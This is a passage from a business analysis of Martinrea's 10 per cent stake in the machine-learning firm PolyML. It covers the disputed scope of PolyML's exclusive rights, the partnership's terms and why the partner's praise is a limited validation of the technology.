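The two companies describe the exclusive rights differently. According to PolyML, they cover solutions specific to the automotive industry, and PolyML can use its core technology elsewhere. Martinrea's version also includes "other select industrial applications", subject to conditions. Manufacturing is one of PolyML's main markets, and if Martinrea's version is right, some factories outside the car industry may be off limits to PolyML too.

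The companies also signed a multi-year agreement to use PolyML's technology in Martinrea's plants and to develop new products together, which they may sell to others. PolyML planned to spend the money on hiring more technical and delivery staff and expanding in finance and health care.

Witzel called the deal "an important validation of our technology". The deal is some evidence of that, since Martinrea was already a customer and had seen the software at work before it bought shares. But Martinrea now benefits if PolyML's reputation grows, so its later praise deserves more caution. A car-parts manufacturer's approval also doesn't show that a bank regulator would accept the software, and PolyML named no bank or hospital customers in either announcement.

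Martinrea's *Annual Information Form* (2026), filed in March, confirmed the 10 per cent stake. Chief executive Pat D'Eramo told investors in August that AI and machine learning across the company's plants would be key to improving profit margins, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Martinrea International Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Martinrea wants to raise its adjusted operating margin from 5.6 per cent in 2025 to between 6.5 and 7 per cent by 2028. D'Eramo did not mention PolyML in his opening remarks, and neither company is known to have announced the second half of the investment.
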